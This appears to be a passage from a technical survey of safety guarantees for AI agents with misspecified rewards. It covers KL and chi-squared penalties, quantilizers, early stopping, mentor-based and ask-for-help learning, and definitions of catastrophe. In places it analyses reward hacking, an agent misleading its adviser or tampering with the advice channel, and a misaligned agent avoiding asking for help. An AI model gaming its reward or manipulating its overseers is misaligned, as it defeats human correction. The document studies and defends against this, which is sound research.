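They also prove a positive result for an error X that is light-tailed and independent of true utility V. The reason is easiest to see when both tails are as light as a normal distribution's. The weight e^((V+X)/β) then factors into e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), so training shifts the distribution of V exactly as it would without any error. If V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β goes to zero. When V and X are normally distributed with equal variance, a given gain in utility requires twice as much KL divergence as with a perfect proxy.

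Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 if V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of V, and its tail is light. But an extremely high score nearly always comes from a large error on a reply with V no higher than 1. As the required score rises, the average V of the replies that reach it approaches 1 and goes no further. (The paper gives the limit as zero, which overlooks that replies with V near 1 need a smaller error to reach the score.)

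To find out which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. On 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, the scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, although the search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues attribute the losses that other researchers have measured with such reward models to dependence between error and utility.

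Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, and the reward from a verifier that only accepts or rejects is already bounded. But clipping extreme rewards can itself misspecify the objective. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### Chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty does little to control the coverage coefficient C, which multiplies the proxy's error. If the reference policy takes a certain action once in a million times and the trained policy takes it 1% of the time, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.08, but C is 10. Since C equals √(1 + χ²), a penalty on χ² controls it directly.

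To compare the measures, take a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and calculate its distance from the reference policy in each. Then consider all policies within the same distance. If the reference policy causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, the worst of these policies causes one at the following rate:

| Measure of distance | Value for the quantilizer | Highest possible catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
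| Largest ratio of probabilities | 100 | 0.01% |
| χ² | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 | 38% |

A limit on χ² therefore gives weaker protection against rare events than a cap on the ratio, but much stronger protection than a limit on KL divergence.

A chi-squared penalty also leads to a bound on regret. Let ε be the proxy's root mean squared error under the reference policy. Suppose training selects the policy π̂ that maximizes its proxy value minus β·C(π̂)², and compare it with any other policy whose coefficient is C. The proxy underrates that policy by at most Cε and overrates π̂ by at most C(π̂)·ε. Since π̂ has the higher penalized score, the other policy's proxy value exceeds that of π̂ by at most β(C² − C(π̂)²). Adding these terms, the true value of π̂ falls short by at most

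Cε + βC² + [C(π̂)·ε − β·C(π̂)²]

The bracket is at most ε²/(4β) for any value of C(π̂). With β = ε/(2C), the whole expression is at most 2Cε. Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound of Cε/4 for any method of this type, so in the worst case no other method of this type can improve on 2Cε by more than a factor of eight. Their own method of choosing among sampled replies uses a chi-squared penalty. The designer still needs to know ε and choose a target C.

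### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan replace the assumption of a small error with one about correlation. Let μ̂ and σ̂ be the mean and standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and μ* and σ* those of the true reward. The proxy is *correlated* with the true reward to degree ρ if

E_P[ ((r̂ − μ̂)/σ̂) · ((r* − μ*)/σ*) ] = ρ, with ρ > 0

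They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the policy in Gans's example that always gives the hack is reward hacking, despite the correlation of 0.88.

The definition leads to a guarantee. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the remainder can add at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) to the trained policy's proxy reward. It follows that

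true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

For the policy that always gives the hack, χ² is 49 and the proxy gain is 1.25 standard deviations. The inequality then limits the loss in true acceptability to 2.4 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.2.

If the chi-squared penalty is strong enough, we can calculate the gain exactly. The best policy multiplies each reply's probability by 1 + (r̂ − μ̂)/(2β), provided that this factor is never negative. Its true reward then exceeds the reference policy's by the covariance of the two rewards divided by 2β, so any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward leads to an improvement. In Gans's example, the factor stays nonnegative down to β = 0.036, where true acceptability reaches 0.88. The calculation no longer applies for smaller β, and below about β = 0.0002 the policy always gives the hack.

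For agents that act many times, the penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares actions or visited states. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues found a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed comparing how often policies visit each state. Suppose the reference policy presses a dangerous button with probability one in a million at each step, and the trained policy does so with probability one in a thousand. This adds only 0.006 per step to the KL divergence, but over 1,000 steps the chance of at least one press rises from 0.1% to 63%. If the press can't be undone, the agent may spend much of its time in states that the reference policy rarely visits.

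### Early stopping

Developers can also limit optimization by ending training early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which stopping early guarantees that true value never falls during training.

They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The value of a policy is a linear function of this point, so each reward function has a direction in which value rises fastest. The designer has to know a maximum angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true one. If a training update moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true direction is at most φ + θ. True value can't fall as long as this is no more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to

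cos φ ≥ sin θ

Here cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a share of what moving the same distance straight in the proxy's direction would give. Training should stop when this share falls below sin θ, which is 50% for θ = 30° and 87% for θ = 60°. The share typically falls when the probabilities of low-scoring actions reach zero and the policy has to change direction.

The angle doesn't depend on how common each action is under the reference policy. In Gans's example, the angle between the reward and true acceptability is exactly 90 degrees, so this condition can't guarantee any improvement. The correlation is still 0.88 because it gives the hack a weight of only 2%. Stopping training after a fixed number of updates doesn't provide the guarantee without a bound on the angle.

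### A small amount of optimization can help

The lower bound of Marklund and colleagues applied to an agent that maximizes its proxy without restriction. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, compares a restricted agent's value with V₀, the value of the best policy chosen blindly.

The reference policy in this theorem picks at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent maximizes λ times its proxy value minus the KL divergence from that reference, so λ, the optimization pressure, corresponds to 1/β. The theorem assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the best uninformed policies have some chance of differing in true value. Then for any information budget K > 0, some proxy with I(r*; r̂) ≤ K and some λ > 0 give the agent an expected true reward above V₀.

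Marklund and colleagues' proof uses the proxy ηr* + w, where η is a small positive number and w is independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 outcomes, this proxy carries at most 0.07 bits of information about the true reward. At λ = 0, the agent follows the reference policy and its expected true reward is V₀. As λ increases from 0, the expected true reward initially grows at a rate of η times the average variance of the true values among the reference policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ improves on V₀.

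The theorem guarantees only that the agent does better than V₀ by some amount, which may be tiny. If the reference policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the initial rate of improvement is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 per unit of λ. The claim in the paper's abstract that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is therefore stronger than what the theorem guarantees.

It is also an existence result, so a designer can't use it to determine which λ is safe, or whether any λ is safe for their actual proxy. The proxy in the proof differs from the true objective only by random noise. For other proxies, the rate at which true value initially changes with optimization is the covariance between proxy value and true value under the reference policy. If this covariance is negative, even slight optimization does harm.

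Designers can estimate the covariance by checking a sample of the reference policy's outputs against the truth, but a positive covariance only shows that some optimization helps. In Gans's example, the hack determines where further optimization becomes harmful, and a sample of 30 replies has a 55% chance of missing it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes setting the limit separately for each situation, by reducing the weight of the reward where value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. In simulations with synthetic annotators, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The accompanying theorem shows that the learning process converges, but not that its result is safe. The method also assumes that large reward errors occur only where there is measurable disagreement. If all evaluators approve the same persuasive falsehoods, the reward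 keeps its full weight.

### What the reference policy has to provide

All these limits depend on how safe the reference policy is. If it causes a catastrophe once in a thousand decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one once in ten decisions. Developers also need evidence of how often the reference policy causes catastrophes. If they observe it make 10,000 independent decisions without a catastrophe, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 0.03%, and the quantilizer's rate could then be as high as 3%. To show with the same confidence that the reference policy's rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent decisions without a catastrophe.

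The same inequality limits how much the agent can achieve. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, the quantilizer solves it at most once in ten thousand. A smaller q raises the limit on successes and catastrophes by the same factor, because the inequality applies to every kind of rare outcome. Marklund and colleagues describe reducing the risk without this loss of capability as an important open problem.

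Developers can optimize further by repeating the process, using each trained policy as the reference for the next. Three rounds with q = 0.1 can make an action 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original policy, even though each round raises its probability by at most a factor of 10. To justify trusting each new policy as a reference, developers would have to measure its catastrophe rate directly, which again takes millions of decisions if the rate has to stay near one in a million.

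## Rare catastrophes, irreversible mistakes and asking for help

Developers need a very large number of tests to show that catastrophes are rare. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each of m independent test cases. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−pm) when p is small. If the agent passes all m tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05, which is about 3/m because ln 20 is about 3.

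If a company expects its agent to take a billion actions and wants fewer than one failure on average, p, the chance of failure per action, must be below one in a billion. Showing this takes about three billion clean tests. A single failure in m tests raises the upper limit on p to about 4.7/m. An average of one failure still leaves a 63% chance of at least one. To get that chance below 1%, the company would need about 300 billion clean tests.

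A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. A certified error rate of 0.1% is excellent for most prediction tasks, but it allows a million errors in a billion actions. The error rate also gives every error the same weight, however much damage it does. Suppose that 0.1% of actions are ordinary mistakes that each do 1 unit of damage, while one action in a million does 10 million units of damage. The ordinary mistakes then average 0.001 units of damage per action and the rare ones average 10, yet a test of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of including none of the rare ones.

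### Errors that come at the wrong moment

The bounds for finite and infinite classes belong to the theory of *uniform convergence* and hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, asks in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* whether other kinds of learning guarantee do better.

*Online learning* drops this requirement. The learner receives one case at a time, answers it and then sees the right answer. An adversary may choose the cases. Suppose a list of n policies contains one that is always right. The learner can answer each case by a majority vote among the policies that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of those policies were wrong, and the learner removes them. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ n mistakes, or 100 for 2^100 policies, however many cases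 it sees.

Taylor objects that we can't tell from the bound when these mistakes will happen. One of the hundred may come at a pivotal decision, and if the learner has seen nothing like that decision before, we can't expect it to get the answer right.

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which cases to ask about. If it can always find a question that splits the remaining policies evenly, it can identify the right policy among 2^100 with 100 questions and without making any mistakes. But such a question may not exist. In Taylor's example, the list contains a base policy h₀ and, for each case i, a policy hᵢ that differs from h₀ only in that case. If h₀ is correct, asking about case i rules out only hᵢ, so with a million cases the learner needs a million questions to be sure.

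This problem is nearly solved by the standards of the other two kinds of guarantee. If all cases are equally likely, h₀ has an error rate of at most one in a million. An online learner that votes with the majority makes at most one mistake. Neither bound rules out a catastrophe if a single mistake is enough to cause one.

Taylor notes that classes made up of computer programs can have this problem, because "follow h₀ except in case i" is also a program. She suggests that a learner might prefer h₀ because its description is shorter, but doesn't know whether this works. A rough calculation suggests that preferring shorter descriptions helps less than it seems to. Naming one case in a million takes 20 bits, so a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit gives each program with an exception about a millionth of the weight of h₀. But the million such programs together have about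 95% of the weight of h₀. If stating that there is an exception takes another ten bits, their total weight is about 0.1% of that of h₀, which may still be too much if the exception is a catastrophe.

A reply in the discussion of Taylor's post suggests a more cautious use of the same idea. As long as the list contains the right policy, the learner either identifies that policy or can report its own uncertainty. An agent could then act alone when all the remaining policies agree and ask a person when they don't. In the problem case, the agent would never make a mistake, but it might have to ask a million times.

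### Traps

The mistake bound for online learning also assumes that an error has no effect on later cases. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies environments with *traps*, states that make large losses unavoidable once the agent enters them. In her example, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns nothing forever. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

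If an agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and any first action is fatal in one of them, it can't safely learn which one it is in. More experience doesn't help, because its first action may already be fatal. Over 1,000 steps, the agent loses about 1,000 units of reward in the environment where that action is fatal, or an average of about 500 in each environment if it chooses the action by tossing a coin.

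Most regret bounds for agents avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and others that it returns to its starting state at regular intervals. A third group compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, an agent in a trap has no further regret, because nothing it does makes any difference. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

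### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate an action to an adviser, who acts in the agent's place while the agent observes the action and its result. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that lowers the best value achievable in the long run, and it must take an optimal action with a probability above some ε. The second condition is mild, because an adviser that acts at random can meet it where every action is safe.

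The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under it. The agent takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser has some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser. It also discards hypotheses once they become too unlikely. The agent can learn that an action is safe without trying it, because it knows that the adviser never enters traps.

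Let H be 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. Kosoy proves that the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4) and that the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times as large, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises by a factor of ten. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its adviser.

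The constants are large, however. With 100 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the worst-case bound is vacuous unless H exceeds about 55 trillion steps, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1 and assume that recoverable mistakes cause no loss. The theorem also requires a finite number of states.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations, so the agent may never see the same one twice. In their model, each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

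Total risk is a much stricter measure than average risk. Suppose an agent takes T steps with a catastrophe risk of 1/√T at each. The average risk goes to zero as T grows, which would count as success under an ordinary regret bound. But when T is a million, the risk is 0.1% per step and the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−1000). Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total extra risk to go to zero.

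The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. The mentor follows a fixed policy that need not be optimal. The agent never observes the payoffs, which are the chances of avoiding catastrophe, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations under an assumption called *local generalization*. If the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another at distance D, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L·D, for some constant L, from the chance if it took the mentor's action for that second situation. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 0.1, the extra risk is at most 0.1 percentage points.

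Even with this assumption, safety is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks about a vanishing share of situations, its chance of catastrophe can approach 1 even though the mentor's is zero. To prove this, they divide the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent can only guess in those. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1/40,000, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

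The agent can succeed only if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. A finite *Littlestone dimension* is sufficient. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best online learner when the class contains the right policy, and it is at most log₂ n for a class of n policies. A finite VC dimension is also sufficient if the situations come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily in any small region.

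Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalize the method and extend it to agents that also have to earn reward. Suppose n numbers describe each state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent asks the mentor at random in a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of all steps and uses the answers to learn to predict the mentor. Over T steps, it makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions.
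2. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the nearest state in which the mentor took the same action when asked. If that state is more than T^(−1/(n+1)) away, it asks for help.
3. Each wrong prediction that it acts on therefore adds a risk of at most L·T^(−1/(n+1)). Multiplying this by the number of wrong predictions gives a total extra risk of about L·T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero.

To extend the result to reward, they compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. They now apply local generalization to the probabilities of the next state. If the agent's mistakes shift these probabilities by at most r in total, the total rewards of the two runs differ by at most about rT. An agent that fell into a trap while its mentor did not would have regret close to T, so by the bound this can happen only with a small probability.

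The guarantees compare as follows, again without constants and logarithms:

| Work | Assumed adviser | Quantity bounded | Size of the bound | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Average regret against the best policy | H^(−1/4) | H^(1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Any fixed policy from a learnable class | Extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
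| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Any fixed policy from a learnable class | Total reward lost compared with the mentor | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The rates in the last two rows depend heavily on n. In the 2025 version, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and its average loss of reward per step both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)):

| Numbers that describe a state | Value after a billion steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
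|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 39% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 90% | 10^404 |

The mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of states, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n, so an agent that needs a hundred numbers to describe its situation would ask for help almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

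### Recognizing the unfamiliar

The algorithm also needs exact distances between states. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a test of existing detectors on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation, so the agent was more likely to get help the longer it took. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun.

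Recognizing risk may be easier for language models. In another experiment that Plaut describes, researchers gave 12 models a prompt that told them when to abandon a task. Across 144 simulated tasks with software tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model assigned both scores. The experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of a general reminder to be careful.

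An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that either carries out a fixed policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Acting has a positive reward in one fully familiar situation, and the reward changes gradually with distance from it. If the reward there is 0.5 and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, the reward for acting at a distance of 0.6 is at least −0.1. The agent can therefore explore outwards in small steps. Plaut reports that the average regret of this method goes to zero when situations are independent draws from one distribution. However, mistakes in this model do not affect later situations, so there are no traps.

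### Pessimism about new situations

The mentors in these models know which actions are safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses mentors to limit what an agent with an imperfect reward can do. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow rewards as low as −L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a novel plan but believes it could lose a lot.

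Suppose that L is 99 and the agent currently expects 0.9 per step. A new plan might raise this to 1, but has a probability p of leading permanently to −99. Its expected reward is 1 − 100p, so the agent rejects it unless p is below 0.1%. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the agent would accept the plan if p were below 10%. In an unfamiliar situation, even the agent's usual course may be risky. If the expected value of the best available plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until it rises above −1 again. With these numbers, that happens when every available plan, including the usual course, has at least about a 2% chance of leading permanently to −99. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

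Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes close to its best mentor, or does better, on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Their safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognize in the record of the agent's interactions, such as the first deletion of a customer database. The optimizing part of the agent never triggers such an event before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to specify which events are bad, and the theorem doesn't require the reward to be right, so it directly covers some misspecified objectives. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) presents an earlier version of this approach, in which the agent avoids unprecedented events with arbitrarily high probability.

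The protection ends once there is a precedent. If a mentor has deleted a database for a good reason, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't delete one for a bad reason, unless a short program can tell the two apart. The theorem may not cover a harmful event at all if recognizing it takes a long program.

The agent is also an idealization that no computer can run, because its beliefs cover every computable environment. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines when an agent using a learned predictor would still hand over control at the right times. If the predicted probabilities of whole histories are off by at most b, the estimated value can be too high by up to (L + 1)·b. With L = 99 and b = 0.01, that error can be as large as 1, so the agent might keep control because it estimates the best plan's value as 0 when the true value is −1. The paper adds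 that safety-critical histories may be rare in training, so a small average prediction error does little to ensure accurate predictions for them.

### Safety in the long run and from the start

Some results guarantee only that an agent is *asymptotically* safe, meaning that its behaviour becomes safe in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes. According to one argument, designers can't expect much more, even from an agent that learns human values correctly. Some finite sequence of observations would presumably convince such an agent that people are better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so there is a positive probability that they will write this sequence into the agent's memory. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1. The argument doesn't rule out asymptotic safety, because in the long run the share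 of flipped bits settles at a very low level that a competent learner can cope with.

The argument rules out certainty, but not a very high probability. If the sequence required 1,000 particular bits to flip, each with an independent chance of one in a billion, its probability would be 10^−9,000. Finite-time bounds, which state how close to optimal the agent would be by time t and with what probability, look achievable in environments with a known set of possible states, though perhaps not in completely general ones.

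An agent can satisfy a bound on its performance at time t even if it fell into a trap earlier, as long as it then acts optimally given that it is trapped. Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem because it counts regret from the first step and compares the agent with a policy that stays out of traps. If falling into an early trap would reduce the agent's value to zero, an average regret of 1% of the best achievable value limits the chance of falling into it to about 1%.

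### Repairing a proxy during training

Advisers can also correct the objective itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward function and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and use the comparisons to update the correction.

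A comparison between two behaviours often doesn't settle which score to correct. In the parcel example, the proxy scores the unchecked promise at 0.9 and looking up the order at 0.7. If people prefer the lookup, training could either raise its score or lower the promise's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalize changes to the preferred behaviour's score, so training tends to lower the score of the promise. Where the proxy already matches people's preference, they penalize changes to either score. Both penalties shrink over the rounds in case these assumptions about the proxy are wrong.

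They prove that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average per round goes to zero. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The true total reward of a sequence of actions is a weighted sum of d known features, with limits on the size of the weights and features.
- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the difference in true reward.
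- The developers know how actions change the environment.

A second theorem drops the last assumption in exchange for terms that grow with the number of states and the length of each sequence.

The regret bound contains a constant κ that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because a choice between two very unequal options almost never reveals how much they differ. If total rewards can be as large as 10, κ is about 22,000. With ten features, it then takes about 49 billion rounds for the term d·κ/√T alone to fall to 1. The theorem also assumes that the agent can recover from whatever it did in the previous round, since each round begins from a starting state. This is reasonable in a simulator, but the method works partly by letting the agent exploit the faulty reward and showing people the result, which could cause irreversible harm outside one.

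The experiments used four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy counts all the tomatoes as watered whenever the agent stands on a certain square. Within the number of comparisons that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allowed, their method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, in all four tasks. It also outperformed the reference policy in all four. These results are averages over three runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

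The regret theorems don't cover these experiments, because the theorems apply to a variant that sometimes compares other pairs of policies, which is impractical in tasks this complex. A different theorem shows that once the simpler version's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. However, this theorem assumes error-free comparisons of every pair of behaviours, based on how far each falls short of optimal. In the experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward with some random noise, so the results show how well the method works when feedback has no systematic bias.

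### When the adviser is wrong

An adviser's mistakes affect each of these guarantees differently. Kosoy's agent considers an action safe if every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking it. If the adviser enters a trap even once in a thousand delegations, the theorem no longer applies. The agent may then conclude that the fatal action is safe and take it whenever it expects more reward from doing so.

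The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues degrade more gradually, because they compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe once in 10 million decisions, its chance of causing one over a million steps is 9.5%, and the agent's chance is at most 9.5% plus the theorem's extra risk. Over a billion steps, the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so the guarantee becomes trivial. By the 3/m rule, showing that the mentor's rate is below one in 10 million would take 30 million decisions without a catastrophe.

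When the Golden Handcuffs agent has several mentors, it learns from the best one but is only as safe as the least careful one, because any mentor can set a precedent. If each of ten mentors independently has a 1% chance of setting a particular bad precedent, the chance that at least one of them sets it is 9.6%.

Reward repair can even make a mistake harder to correct. If evaluators prefer the unchecked promise because they can't see the order record, their choice matches the proxy. The training method then treats the score of 0.9 as correct and penalizes changes to it.

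An agent might also influence its adviser. Kosoy's conditions have to hold in every state, including any in which the agent has misled the adviser or tampered with the channel that carries the advice. Her agent maximizes reward, so it may have a reason to seek such a state if its reward is higher there. The agent in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues has no such reason, because it learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes a reward. But that paper's theorem assumes that the mentor's choice depends only on the current state. A mentor who becomes less careful after a thousand routine questions violates this assumption, unless the state includes that history.

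Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help, but says that his approach is meant for training an agent rather than for catching a misaligned one after deployment. The approach aims to make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to ask. This works only if the agent is uncertain in the cases where its objective is wrong. If all its evaluators have approved the same unchecked promises, it may be confident about those cases and never ask.

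## What a theorem for misspecified objectives would have to prove

To prove that an agent with a wrong objective is safe, one must first choose a quantity to bound. Regret is the usual choice, but it compares the agent with the best available policy, which is a poor measure of whether the agent does damage.

### From regret to harm

Safety requires much less than near-optimal behaviour, since an agent that falls well short of the best policy may still be better than no agent. Very small regret does rule out serious harm if the agent could have chosen to change nothing, because the best policy is then worth at least as much as not deploying the agent.

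Other researchers use the worst policy as their reference point. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues object that the worst policy requires an agent that is malicious as well as capable, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does damage as a by-product of pursuing something else. People who cut down a rainforest harm the animals in it, but the animals would be worse off if people set out to torture them. A scale that extends down to the worst policy can also make a disaster look small. If the world without an agent is worth 60, a ruined world 0 and a deliberately cruel one −1,000,000, the drop from 60 to 0 is only 0.006% of the scale.

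Marklund and colleagues therefore define two other reference values. The *baseline value* V∅ is the expected true value if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the expected true value of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, this sequence is independent of the true reward r* and comes from the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. An agent's performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

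V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

When V∅ is higher than V⊥, η measures how much of the gap between them the agent has destroyed. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the gap.

Their mathematical example is the 48 × 48 grid with one cell to seek, S⁺, and one to avoid, S⁻. The grid wraps around at the edges. If d is the number of steps between two cells, the reward for being in cell s is

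r*(s) = e^(−d(s, S⁺)²/50) − e^(−d(s, S⁻)²/50)

S⁺ and S⁻ are independent random cells. Past human effort has brought the starting state to within about ten steps of S⁺ on average. If nobody deploys an agent, people move the state one step closer to S⁺ with probability 0.8 at each time step and leave it where it is with probability 0.2.

Any given cell is equally likely to lie near S⁺ or S⁻, so its expected reward is zero. A sequence of cells chosen without regard to r* therefore has an expected value of zero, which is the orthogonal value. The starting state has an expected reward of about 0.41. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.41/0.1 = 4.1. The improvements people would later make add another 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8.

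An agent that froze the grid in its starting state would have a value of 4.1, which is 47% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, even though it would destroy nothing that already existed. The definition counts lost progress as harm, just as it does lost achievements.

A bad path through a grid is not a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues use the building game Minecraft to argue that the gap is large enough to be catastrophic. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A uniform distribution over all arrangements takes only 12 symbols of Python code to describe, apart from the standard opening and closing, and a state drawn from it is a jumble of blocks with no city. Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that any program of 12 symbols or fewer could describe a desirable city. Such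 a program could not describe a city the player detests either, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value in this world therefore amounts to losing the city, which is far better than the worst case.

This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the player's ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological, but they leave open why simple states in ordinary languages should be undesirable.

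They also considered replacing the baseline with the value of acting at random. Random actions would be nearly harmless in Minecraft but could be ruinous in another environment, so the reference point would mean different things in different environments. Kosoy has proposed using the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as the reference point, which is close to the baseline value and fits the theorems about mentors.

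The definition is unsuitable for a safety theorem as it stands because V is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including which agent the design process will produce. Suppose the baseline is 1, the orthogonal value is 0, and a design process produces an agent worth 1.2 in 99 cases out of 100 and an agent worth 0 in the remaining case. The average is 1.188, so the performance counts as beneficial despite a 1% chance of losing everything. A theorem should instead limit the probability that the agent the developers actually get falls below the threshold.

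### Probably approximately aligned policies

The closest attempt at a complete theorem comes from Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* They consider an agent that makes decisions for a society of N people, such as setting tax rates. Each person i has a utility uᵢ(s) for every state s of society, between U_min and U_max. A social welfare function combines the utilities into one number, the power mean

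W(s) = ((1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ(s)^q)^(1/q)

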